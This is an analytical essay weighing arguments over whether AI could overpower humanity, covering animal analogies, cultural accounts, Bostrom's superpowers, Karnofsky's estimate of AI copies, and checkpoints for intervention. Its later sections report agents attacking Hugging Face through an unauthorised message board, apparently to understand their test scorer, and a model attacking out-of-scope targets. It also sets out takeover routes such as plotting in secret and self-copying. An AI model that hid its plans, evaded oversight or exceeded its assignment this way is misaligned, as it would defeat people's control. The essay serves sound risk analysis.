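Narayanan and Kapoor's views on the economy have held up well so far. In May 2026, they noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average. Even *ai is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Ordinary growth in 2026 is evidence against people who expected rapid economic change by now, but not against the feasibility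 premise, which isn't about the economy.

Their view conflicts more directly with the feasibility premise over what AI could ever do. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and think there are few real-world intellectual tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that skilled forecasting teams with simple tools are already close to the limit of accuracy that the available information allows. Both predictions are risky in the way Lakatos wanted, because someone who expects superintelligence would expect them to fail.

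Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held when the blog Astral Codex Ten published *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. On its rough scale, an average person scores 0, GPT-4 also scores 0, the best AI system built specially for forecasting scores 30, and professional "superforecasters" score 35. AI has therefore covered most of the distance in a few years, and the prediction will be tested if AI passes 35. The evidence on persuasion looks worse for them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity isn't against a person's interests.

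They could also give a more general reply. They believe that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so an advance in AI may also improve the people it competes with. If those people are allowed only simple tools, as the original prediction specified, AI could clearly beat them and prove the prediction wrong. If they are allowed the best AI available, it is hard to see how AI could ever win by much. The prediction would then be as difficult to refute as proponents' claims about superintelligence, which critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu call unfalsifiable.

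## What does human dominance over other animals show about AI?

People who argue for the takeover premise often begin by comparing humans with other animals. Humans are weaker than gorillas and slower than leopards, yet we decide how much forest both have left. If that is because we are cleverer, then AI that is cleverer than us might one day have the same power over us.

### The gorilla problem

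In his comparison with gorillas in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to abilities of the human brain that other animals lack. He infers that machines with better brains than ours could become very powerful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), uses chimpanzees to answer Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, so by Kelly's reasoning we aren't smarter than they are. Russell replies that this doesn't help animals that "survive only because we deign to allow it". In *Human Compatible*, he uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could stay in charge alongside much more intelligent machines.

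Chollet wrote an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a surrounding culture, and because exceptional intelligence doesn't bring exceptional power. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why these arguments don't also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket, yet humans became capable enough to walk on the moon.

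This is a fair way to use the analogy, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. If Chollet's arguments would rule out something that has already happened, there is something wrong with them. But it is a much bigger step to say that AI would actually overpower us. For that, the analogy has to work as an inference:

1. Humans are more intelligent than other animals.
2. Humans dominate other animals.
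3. Humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent.
4. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans.
5. So a superintelligence could dominate humans.

People often leave out line 3, but lines 1 and 2 don't imply it. The conclusion also requires the same cause to work again at a higher level. The two cases differ in that, as Bostrom himself points out, "we get to make the first move", while gorillas had no say in what humans would be like.

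### A sample of one

The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks at how non-human animals of unequal intelligence live side by side. Leopards fairly often kill the chimpanzees that share their forests. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it or wipes out the animals that threaten it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) adds that elephants don't rule gnats, even though elephants are smarter.

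Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky explains in his reply to Chollet for a different purpose, shows how much depends on which cases we count. After M successes and N failures, the rule gives

P(success next time) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If humans are the only case, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 chance that the more intelligent side dominates next time. If we also count the failure of chimpanzees to dominate leopards and of elephants to dominate gnats, the chance falls to 2/5. But the rule treats all the cases as alike, which a defender of the analogy would dispute. One reader of the post suggests that all other animals have such low intelligence that other traits matter more. On this view, intelligence starts to matter more than teeth and muscle somewhere between the chimpanzee level and ours.

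The post also describes a divide between humans and other animals, but leaves open whether there is another above us. The analogy may not need a second divide. If intelligence outweighs everything else beyond a certain level, the more intelligent side might win above that level.

Comparisons between people give little support to this idea. Grace reports a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and she notes that Mensa isn't a major force in the world. Yudkowsky replies that people are too similar for us to learn much from such comparisons. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and he couldn't have been born with a complex new mental ability. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten (0.5¹⁰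 ≈ 0.001), so natural selection wouldn't favour the genes much.

The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), thinks the human range is wider than this suggests, at least in chess. A beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Perfect play might be worth about 3600, in which case the gap between a beginner and Carlsen would be more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. But a player 700 points behind can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games, so humans could be near the top of the scale and still lose almost every time.

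Chess may make intelligence look more decisive than it is, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Another reader of the LessWrong post mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, however clever. This kind of threat might help humans against AI, but only if humans could still do something the AI wanted to avoid.

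### Is it brains or culture?

Critics of line 3 say that human power comes from culture. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that other people made and passed on, and from the banks and communication systems that let strangers cooperate.

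Vinding identifies two big differences between modern humans and chimpanzees: symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. He calls each a "zero-to-one" difference, a step from having none of something to having some, and argues that neither step can happen again. An AI might improve on our physics, for example, but nobody can repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He adds that most of the gap between chimpanzees and us opened up between early humans and modern ones, over thousands of years of cultural change.

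David Chapman makes a similar point in *Better without AI*, in a passage that a reader quotes under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. They began to accumulate technologies that made a big difference only a few thousand years ago, apparently without becoming innately more intelligent. According to the podcast Fluidity, which carries an audio edition of the book, he concludes that superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers.

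Chapman exaggerates, because people had fire and spears and had settled Australia long before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. But our species is about 200,000 years old, perhaps more, and farming is only about 12,000 years old. People with essentially modern brains spent more than nine-tenths of their history as foragers, so their brains can't fully explain what happened afterwards.

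### Herrmann's experiment

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick as a tool. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what a person was looking at.

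| Group | Physical tasks solved | Social tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The children outperformed the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, whereas greater general intelligence should have put them ahead on both kinds. This suggests that humans stand out early in life for their talent for learning from others, which lets them acquire everything else.

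However, the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the experimenters were human, and apes may find it harder to read a human than another ape. The children were also very young. Adults reason about physical things far better than two-year-olds do, and the experiment can't show how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from brain growth.

### Lost technology

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the best-known case for the cultural account, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human power is collective. *Limits to Learning*, another LessWrong post, draws on his work and describes European explorers who starved in the Arctic. They were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit who lived there, but they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes.

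Henrich also describes groups that lost technology. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit community in north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and their descendants went without them until other Inuit arrived in the 1860s and taught them to make both.

His most disputed example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had much simpler tools than people on the mainland. They no longer made bone tools or caught fish, although their ancestors had done both.

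In 2004 Henrich published a model of how this could happen. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, but a typical learner falls short by an amount α. The results vary, with a spread of β, so a lucky learner occasionally does better than the teacher. In a group of N learners, the average skill changes each generation by about

−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the teacher. A group needs about 1,700 learners to avoid losing a skill if α is eight times β, and about 4,500 for a harder skill with α nine times β. So a small, isolated group can lose its most difficult skills without anyone becoming less intelligent.

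Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read argue that the Tasmanians' tools suited the island, and that the complexity of foragers' tools depends more on the environment than on population size. Hunting seals and gathering shellfish may also have been a better use of time than fishing. If so, the Tasmanians hadn't forgotten anything they needed. The Greenland case is harder to explain this way, because that community took up kayaks and bows again once someone could teach them. Henrich's general point therefore doesn't depend on Tasmania, though his claim about population size has less support without it.

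### Brains made the culture possible

Defenders of the analogy can reply that culture needs a brain that can absorb it. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and no chimpanzee raised in a human home has learned to read books. Bostrom also takes culture into account. In the first chapter of his book, he says that changes in the brain let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations.

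The cultural account doesn't really deny this. According to *Limits to Learning*, culture and genes shaped each other. For example, cooking made large jaws and long guts unnecessary, while tools and language rewarded larger brains. *Limits to Learning* also claims that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". This seems too strong, because the same post describes human brains as genetically adapted to absorb culture quickly, which is surely a difference in mental ability.

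Line 3 is therefore more plausible if it is revised to say that humans dominate because their brains let them build up and share knowledge. But on this version, being better than us at reasoning might not be enough for an AI to dominate us. It would need a large advantage in acquiring knowledge, keeping it and passing it on.

### What AI would inherit

AI may well have that advantage. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily outperform humans at extracting information from humanity's existing stock and at coordinating with each other. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and every copy starts with everything the original learnt.

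In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes α zero, so even a tiny population of AI systems would never lose a skill. But perfect copying also produces no spread in skill, so β is zero too and the skill never improves. To improve it, the copies would have to try different things and share the results. Sharing is fairly easy with software, but somebody has to set it up.

Grace also lists ways AI might inherit less than a person does. People learn many things by living and working with others, and some knowledge exists only in machinery, such as a factory whose owner couldn't explain how to build it. A person's power also depends on having a job, property and legal rights, which humans might not give to AI.

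Yudkowsky thinks AI might not need much of this inheritance. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without studying any of their games, and he sees no strong reason why a general AI couldn't do the same in science. *Limits to Learning* gives a good reason for doubt. The rules of Go are fully known, so the program could generate as much accurate practice as it needed. Nobody has an equally accurate simulator of the whole world, and an AI that had to learn by trial and error might fail conspicuously before it succeeded.

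Inheriting human culture also makes a sudden leap less likely. In a published conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had once found it fairly compelling that AI would take off quickly because humans had. He changed his mind because the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that won't occur when people train AI. An AI that has human culture from the start can't get a sudden boost from acquiring it. This affects how abruptly AI might pull ahead more than how far ahead it could eventually get.

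Vinding is probably right that the step from no culture to some culture can't recur, but domination doesn't require such a step. The British colonists who arrived in Tasmania in 1803 and the Aboriginal Tasmanians both had language and cumulative technology. Within about thirty years the colonists had taken the island, and violence, disease and exile had destroyed most of its original population. The colonists' advantages were a matter of degree. They had guns, ships and a large empire to supply them, but they weren't more intelligent as individuals.

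Vinding also argues that we can understand future AI much better than chimpanzees understand us, because we have physics, economics and game theory. He may be right, but a general understanding may not be much protection. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. That person has language and could eventually learn the physics, but wouldn't recognise the design as a way to cool a house. Similarly, a beginner at chess can understand the rules and still not see why she is losing.

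### From one AI to a population

If the cultural account is right, humans came to dominate other animals as populations over many generations, not as individuals. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By this reasoning, an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person should achieve somewhat more than a person but far less than a society.

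The closest AI counterpart to humanity would be a large population of systems that learn from one another. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) describes how AI might use human language and symbols to build its own culture, and compares this to the arrival of an alien civilisation.

Yudkowsky doubts that it matters much whether there is one AI or many. He thinks a hundred agents that behave coherently would have the same effect as one. He adds that humans combine their abilities badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. But Kasparov had learnt from the same chess culture as his opponents, and volunteers on a forum are much less organised than a company or an army.

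Yudkowsky is right that a single system could consist of many copies that pool everything they learn. It would then be a population in the relevant sense. *Superintelligence 5*, another part of Grace's reading group, explains that Bostrom calls this a *collective superintelligence*. It consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, and Bostrom illustrates it with the gap between animals and humans. If that gap comes largely from culture, it illustrates collective superintelligence at least as well.

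The analogy is imperfect even for a population of AI systems. Chimpanzees can't read our books and so gain nothing from what we discover, but people could use much of what AI discovers and would at first own the systems that discover it. Grace sees no reason for moderately superhuman AI to build up a separate stock of knowledge, any more than a household does today. AI systems would have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees only if they kept their discoveries to themselves or made discoveries that people couldn't use or defend against.

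### How much support does each reading get?

Human dominance over other animals gives little support to the claim that a single AI system could overpower humanity, unless that system is large enough to work like a society. Even then, it would have to defeat other AI systems as well as humans, whereas gorillas had no allies as capable as the humans they faced.

Human dominance over other animals better supports the collective reading. Humans got ahead by sharing and accumulating knowledge, and AI systems could plausibly do both much faster than we can. This is a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI could overpower humanity, but a single case can't establish that it would. It also doesn't show whether AI systems would cooperate with each other instead of with their owners, or what they could do to defeat us. Judging what they could do requires evidence about areas such as hacking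 and weapons.

Gorillas are a good example of losing control without a contest. Humans never had to fight them. People cleared forests for farms and mines, mostly without thinking about gorillas, and the gorillas still lost control of their future. But gorillas never handed anything over, whereas in gradual disempowerment people choose to give work and decisions to AI.

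## Could a superintelligence overpower humanity?

There are two main arguments that AI could defeat a world with armies, police forces and eight billion people. One is that AI would think much better than we do. The other is that it could come to rival us in numbers, even if it were no cleverer than we are.

### Better minds

Bostrom argues from quality. *Superintelligence 8*, another part of Grace's reading group, summarises the chapter in which he lists six skills that an AI would find especially useful for taking control of the world:

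- *Intelligence amplification*: making itself smarter.
- *Strategizing*: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- *Social manipulation*: winning support and escaping human control.
- *Hacking*: stealing money and computing power.
- *Technology research*: developing weapons and surveillance.
- *Economic productivity*: earning money to pay for everything else.

Bostrom counts one of these skills as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of the world combined. An AI with all six superpowers would therefore overpower humanity almost by definition. It is less clear that a superintelligence would have them, because it could be better than any individual hacker without being better than all the world's security engineers combined.

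Bostrom offers two ways to close this gap. One is that some skills can produce others, so an AI that excelled at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. The other is an intelligence explosion. In his scenario, the resulting AI makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be friendly, then acts openly. Without an explosion, the AI may spend years being better than any individual but weaker than civilisation, and it would have to keep its plan secret the whole time.

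The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks Bostrom is wrong to assume that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom likens a supercomputer's relation to a person to a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from quality, in a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called *We'd Lose*. They argue that a superintelligence would win, without claiming to know how. Adler's review of the book explains that they distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Similarly, you can predict that you will lose to the chess program Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play.

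This is a fair reply to critics who demand a detailed scenario. If you could describe exactly how a much better player would beat you, you would be nearly as good as that player. Refuting every proposed scenario also doesn't show that no scenario would work. But the two predictions are easy because we have watched many ice cubes melt and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. No AI has fought humanity, so the comparison assumes that such a fight would be like a chess game, which critics deny.

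### More minds

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues instead from the number of AI systems there could be. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He supposes that AI can do anything a remote worker can do from a computer, but no better, and that the AI systems work together to overthrow humanity.

His estimate depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetical operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The computers that did the training could therefore run the AI for

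10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years,

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. It may even be an underestimate of the work they could do. A copy that never stops puts in 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so 300 million copies would do the work of about 1.3 billion people.

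Karnofsky's estimate assumes future computers. He imagines human-level AI arriving around 2036 and takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate, and that training uses about ten times her central estimate of what would be available by then. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run as he assumes, and training used a hundredth as much, the same calculation would give only 300,000 copies, about the workforce of a large company. But he treats the first batch as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

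One objection is that people could unplug the computers. Karnofsky expects AI to be used throughout the economy by then, perhaps operating robots and weapons, and to behave well until it has a real chance of winning, as revolutionaries usually do. It would need somewhere to run that people couldn't shut down or didn't know about, which human allies might help it get. Keeping AI scarce might not be safe either. The researcher Carl Shulman describes a world with few AI systems and plenty of spare computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because one escaped AI could copy itself many times.

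The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the copies all work together against us. Grace points out that the danger depends on how much of AI's work goes towards taking power, rather than on its total work. If 1% of Karnofsky's copies plotted in secret while the others did their jobs, there would be three million plotters, and some of the other copies might have the job of looking for them. Three million skilled plotters would still be alarming, but they would no longer be comparable to humanity.

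The two arguments support different readings of the takeover premise. Bostrom's is about a single system and depends on that system being far superior to us, whereas Karnofsky's is about AI collectively and doesn't require superintelligence. Karnofsky's argument could therefore succeed even if intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level.

### Starting without a knight

Humans would begin any conflict with most of the money, weapons, land and legal authority, and Grace knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence would eventually outweigh all of these. The takeover premise requires that a more intelligent agent's share of control over the world will grow even if a less intelligent agent has more control now. Grace distinguishes this from a claim it is easily confused with, that an agent with more control now will tend to gain a larger share. That claim would favour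 humans, because they would start with most of the resources.

Chess games at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one of its pieces, can measure how much skill makes up for missing resources. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game match 5–1 against the chess program Komodo, which started each game without a knight.

We can put a rough number on the knight. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

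1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. Komodo's rating was about a thousand points above Smerdon's, so in normal chess he could expect about one point in three hundred games. He actually scored five out of six, as he would against somebody about 280 points weaker than himself. The knight was therefore worth nearly 1,300 rating points to him. This is only approximate, because six games is a small sample and the ratings of people and programs aren't strictly comparable.

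Later programs have done better at these odds. By 2025, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained for odds games was beating grandmasters at fast chess after starting a knight down. An ordinary program chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it does little to steer toward positions that people find confusing when it is a knight down. The new version does steer toward them. So a material lead that protected a grandmaster from one superhuman program wasn't enough against another, at least in fast games.

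Chess may mislead us about a real conflict in several ways. Some make AI look weaker than it would be. Players take turns, so a program that thinks a million times faster still gets only one move for each of ours. It also can't hide its pieces, buy another queen or persuade our bishop to change sides. Other differences make AI look stronger than it would be. A chess program has practised on millions of games with exactly the same rules, but an AI might get only one attempt at taking over the world, in conditions it had never met before. Its human opponents could also change the rules or cut off its electricity. And we don't know how large a handicap AI would have. If our advantages are worth a knight, they may not be enough, but no program can beat a competent player when it starts with only its king.

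Companies may be a better comparison in some respects. Grace notes that large corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability, so an argument that any such system would take over the world seems to apply to them too. Corporations cause serious harm, but people mostly keep them under control. One difference is that a corporation consists of people, who can resign, inform the police or refuse an order. Grace concludes that the case for an AI takeover has to rely on that difference, not on superhuman ability alone.

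### Experiments take time

Kelly's objection that thinking can't replace experiments also applies to takeover, because an AI that needed new weapons would have to test them. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates what intelligence can do by itself, and quotes his 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

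Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in a billion for an apple near the ground. Over a one-metre fall, the two theories differ by less than a nanometre, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider relativity as a possibility, not that it would know relativity was true. But building a weapon that works requires knowing which possibility is true, and finding that out would take much better instruments than a webcam.

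A clever experimenter can still learn more from each experiment, avoid unnecessary ones and run many at once. Grace describes a future in which AI brings a short golden age of science, after which progress is extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them. An AI might not need new science to overpower humanity, since existing weapons are very destructive and hacking computers doesn't depend on slow biological processes such as cell growth.

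The need for experiments therefore makes a sudden victory with unheard-of technology less likely, but it doesn't rule out a slower one. To run experiments, the AI also has to use laboratories and factories, where somebody might notice what it is doing. The delay helps people only if they notice and act on it.

### Chaos limits plans as well as forecasts

Chaos, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, would also limit an AI's plans. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts illustrates this with a pinball machine. Suppose that each bounce makes an error in the ball's position five times larger. If we start with an error the size of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, then after twelve bounces it has grown to

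10^-10 × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 metres,

or more than two centimetres, and we no longer know which way the ball will go next. A mind a million times better at arithmetic would have exactly the same problem. People and societies may be chaotic in a similar way, in which case an AI couldn't work out years ahead how generals, voters and markets would respond to what it did.

But good pinball players watch the ball and use the flippers when it comes near, instead of predicting twelve bounces. An AI could correct its course in the same way, and it could prefer plans that work across a wide range of outcomes.

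This reply works better for some kinds of takeover than for others. Karnofsky's large population of AI systems could adapt as it went along, but Bostrom's AI has to prepare in secret and may not be able to correct a mistake without people finding out. Chaos would also disrupt the plans of the people trying to stop the AI, but they have the easier task if one lucky discovery is enough to expose its plan.

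### People have AI too

People usually compare AI with humans who don't have AI. Grace calls human-level capability "a moving target". An AI that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an illustrator in 2015, but hardly faster than an illustrator in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people always have tools as capable as the AI they face, that AI might never become much more capable than they are.

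Grace gives three reasons why an AI acting on its own might still have an advantage. Some abilities may be impossible to build into a tool without also giving it goals of its own. An agent that knows the final goal can make each small decision with that goal in mind. And a skill inside one's own mind is more convenient than a tool. Grace thinks the third reason matters mainly for quick, minor tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic may help someone save money on groceries, but anyone buying a house will get out a calculator.

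The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in 2022. They think AI's advantage is greatest in tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, such as writing a program or designing a molecule. They argue that in long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country, the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence soon brings little benefit, and that the most successful leaders aren't usually the cleverest people. If they are right, human leaders who use AI for the short-term tasks would be about as strong as an AI with long-term plans of its own.

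Events since 2022 have weakened this objection somewhat. Grace imagined that people using tools would still do most large, important tasks, such as advanced science. Companies now leave much longer tasks to AI agents, because having a person approve every step takes time. In chess, too, people working with programs could beat the programs alone around 2005, but the programs have since become so good that human help adds little or nothing. Long-term strategy could be different, since nobody can practise it millions of times, as programs do with chess.

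This defence also depends on whether people can trust their tools. Karnofsky is most worried about AI systems that coordinate across the world, including those people rely on for help. If the AI that guards a network secretly helps the attacker, people are worse off than they would be without AI. Grace expects distrust to make employers less willing to use such systems, which would slow their rise. So better AI tools make a takeover considerably harder as long as many of them work for us, and whether they would depends partly on their goals.

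### Would people stop it in time?

Some critics accept that a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous but think people would have many chances to stop it first. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They reconstruct it from articles and interviews and identify five checkpoints:

1. People could decide not to build a superintelligence.
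2. They could keep control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
3. They could stop short of a fully automated economy.
4. They could keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.
5. They could shut it down if it became threatening.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on us for its power stations and chips, just as we depend on plants for oxygen, so it would want to keep us alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

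Swoboda and colleagues don't think the last four checkpoints would work. A superintelligence is by definition much better than people at planning and persuasion, so they expect it to find resources without our permission, break into the systems it needs, and copy itself before anyone tries to shut it down. They may be right, but they partly assume what they are trying to prove. A superintelligence would by definition make better plans than we do, but it doesn't follow that any of them would succeed against people who controlled the power supply and were watching for signs of trouble.

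They find the first checkpoint more promising but see two problems with it. First, developers may not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly and nobody understands well how these systems work. Second, as with any ban, rivals might carry on. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading company joined it.

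Companies have become slightly more willing to stop since then. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites. This shows that a developer can respond to a warning even when it could make a lot of money by continuing. But OpenAI paused in response to its own accidents, rather than under an agreement with its rivals.

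The first checkpoint also has no bearing on whether the takeover premise is true. Someone can follow Pinker's advice precisely because she thinks a superintelligence would win. The last four challenge the premise, and the argument is strongest when it combines them with slow progress. An AI that was still bad at hiding its intentions would then have to get past several checkpoints before it was strong enough to ignore them. The automated economy is the weakest case for the argument, because people are building it gradually and on purpose and may never think of it as a checkpoint.

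### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes how his team of three at the RAND Corporation studied whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out, and they tried to disprove it.

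| Threat | Could it cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with every existing weapon | People are too widely dispersed, and some farmland would escape the fallout |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Isolated communities are the main obstacle |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move to places that were still habitable |
| Deliberate heating with much stronger greenhouse gases | Possibly | It would take industrial production on a huge scale, hidden from international monitoring |

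A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. His team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause but not impossible. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its intentions, and keep going after society had collapsed.

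*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on LessWrong, calls RAND's conclusion that human extinction would be very hard to cause "vastly overconfident". It argues that the report leaves out much of what worries leading AI scientists, and that an AI could steal money and hire people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. The reply acknowledges that its own scenario is speculative and that more calculation would do little to settle whether it is plausible. The RAND team relied on known threats, so their study can't rule out a method that only a superintelligence would think of, though that possibility isn't evidence that such a method exists.

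The takeover premise also requires much less than extinction. To disempower humanity, an AI would only have to leave people unable to decide their own future. A plague that left 800,000 survivors wouldn't cause extinction, but the survivors might be unable to stop an AI from taking control. So the RAND study is good evidence against the claim that a hostile AI could easily kill everybody, but much weaker evidence that such an AI couldn't overpower us.

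The fourth requirement applies to both outcomes. An AI that couldn't run power stations and make chips without people would destroy itself by destroying civilisation. It could still try to rule people instead of killing them, but it would depend on workers who might strike or sabotage it. The takeover premise therefore depends heavily on how soon robots can do this work, even if AI becomes superhuman at everything one can do on a computer.

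### The evidence of 2026

By 2026 AI could do some of the tasks on Bostrom's list of superpowers. But to have a superpower in his sense, an AI must outdo the rest of the world, and the available tests compare AI only with individuals, older models or single organisations.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, so it takes planning over several steps.

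A success rate of 29.2% is more worrying than it sounds, because software can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.708^10 ≈ 97%.

However, real defenders might notice one of the failures and block the rest. They could also use similar models to find and repair weaknesses first. The test shows that AI can carry out a complicated attack on its own initiative, but not that it could attack the world's networks faster than people could repair them, or that it could keep control of what it captured.

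The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best evidence on persuasion. It found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. This is probably the clearest case of AI beating human experts at one of Bostrom's six skills. But giving some money to a good cause is a small decision that most people are happy to make. It would be much harder to persuade an officer to hand over a weapon, or a government to give up power, while colleagues, journalists and other AI systems argued against it. Grace suggests that if advertisements became more persuasive, people would soon learn what to expect and get better at resisting them.

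AI agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. This gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would coordinate, since no one had told these ones to. It also counts against Schmidt's confidence that people would notice. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

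The agents weren't trying to take over anything, though. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored their test worked. They broke into one company that wasn't expecting them, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what they had done. To take over, they would have had to hold out against people who knew about them and wanted to stop them, which no AI has had to do so far.

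## Would one AI system or developer get far enough ahead of all the others?

If the takeover premise is read as a claim about a single AI system, it depends on one system or developer getting far ahead of the rest. Otherwise, an AI that tried to take over would face rival systems almost as capable as itself, some of which would obey their owners.

### Why Bostrom expected a winner

Bostrom's argument depends on the speed of *takeoff*, his word for the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. At speeds in between, either could happen.

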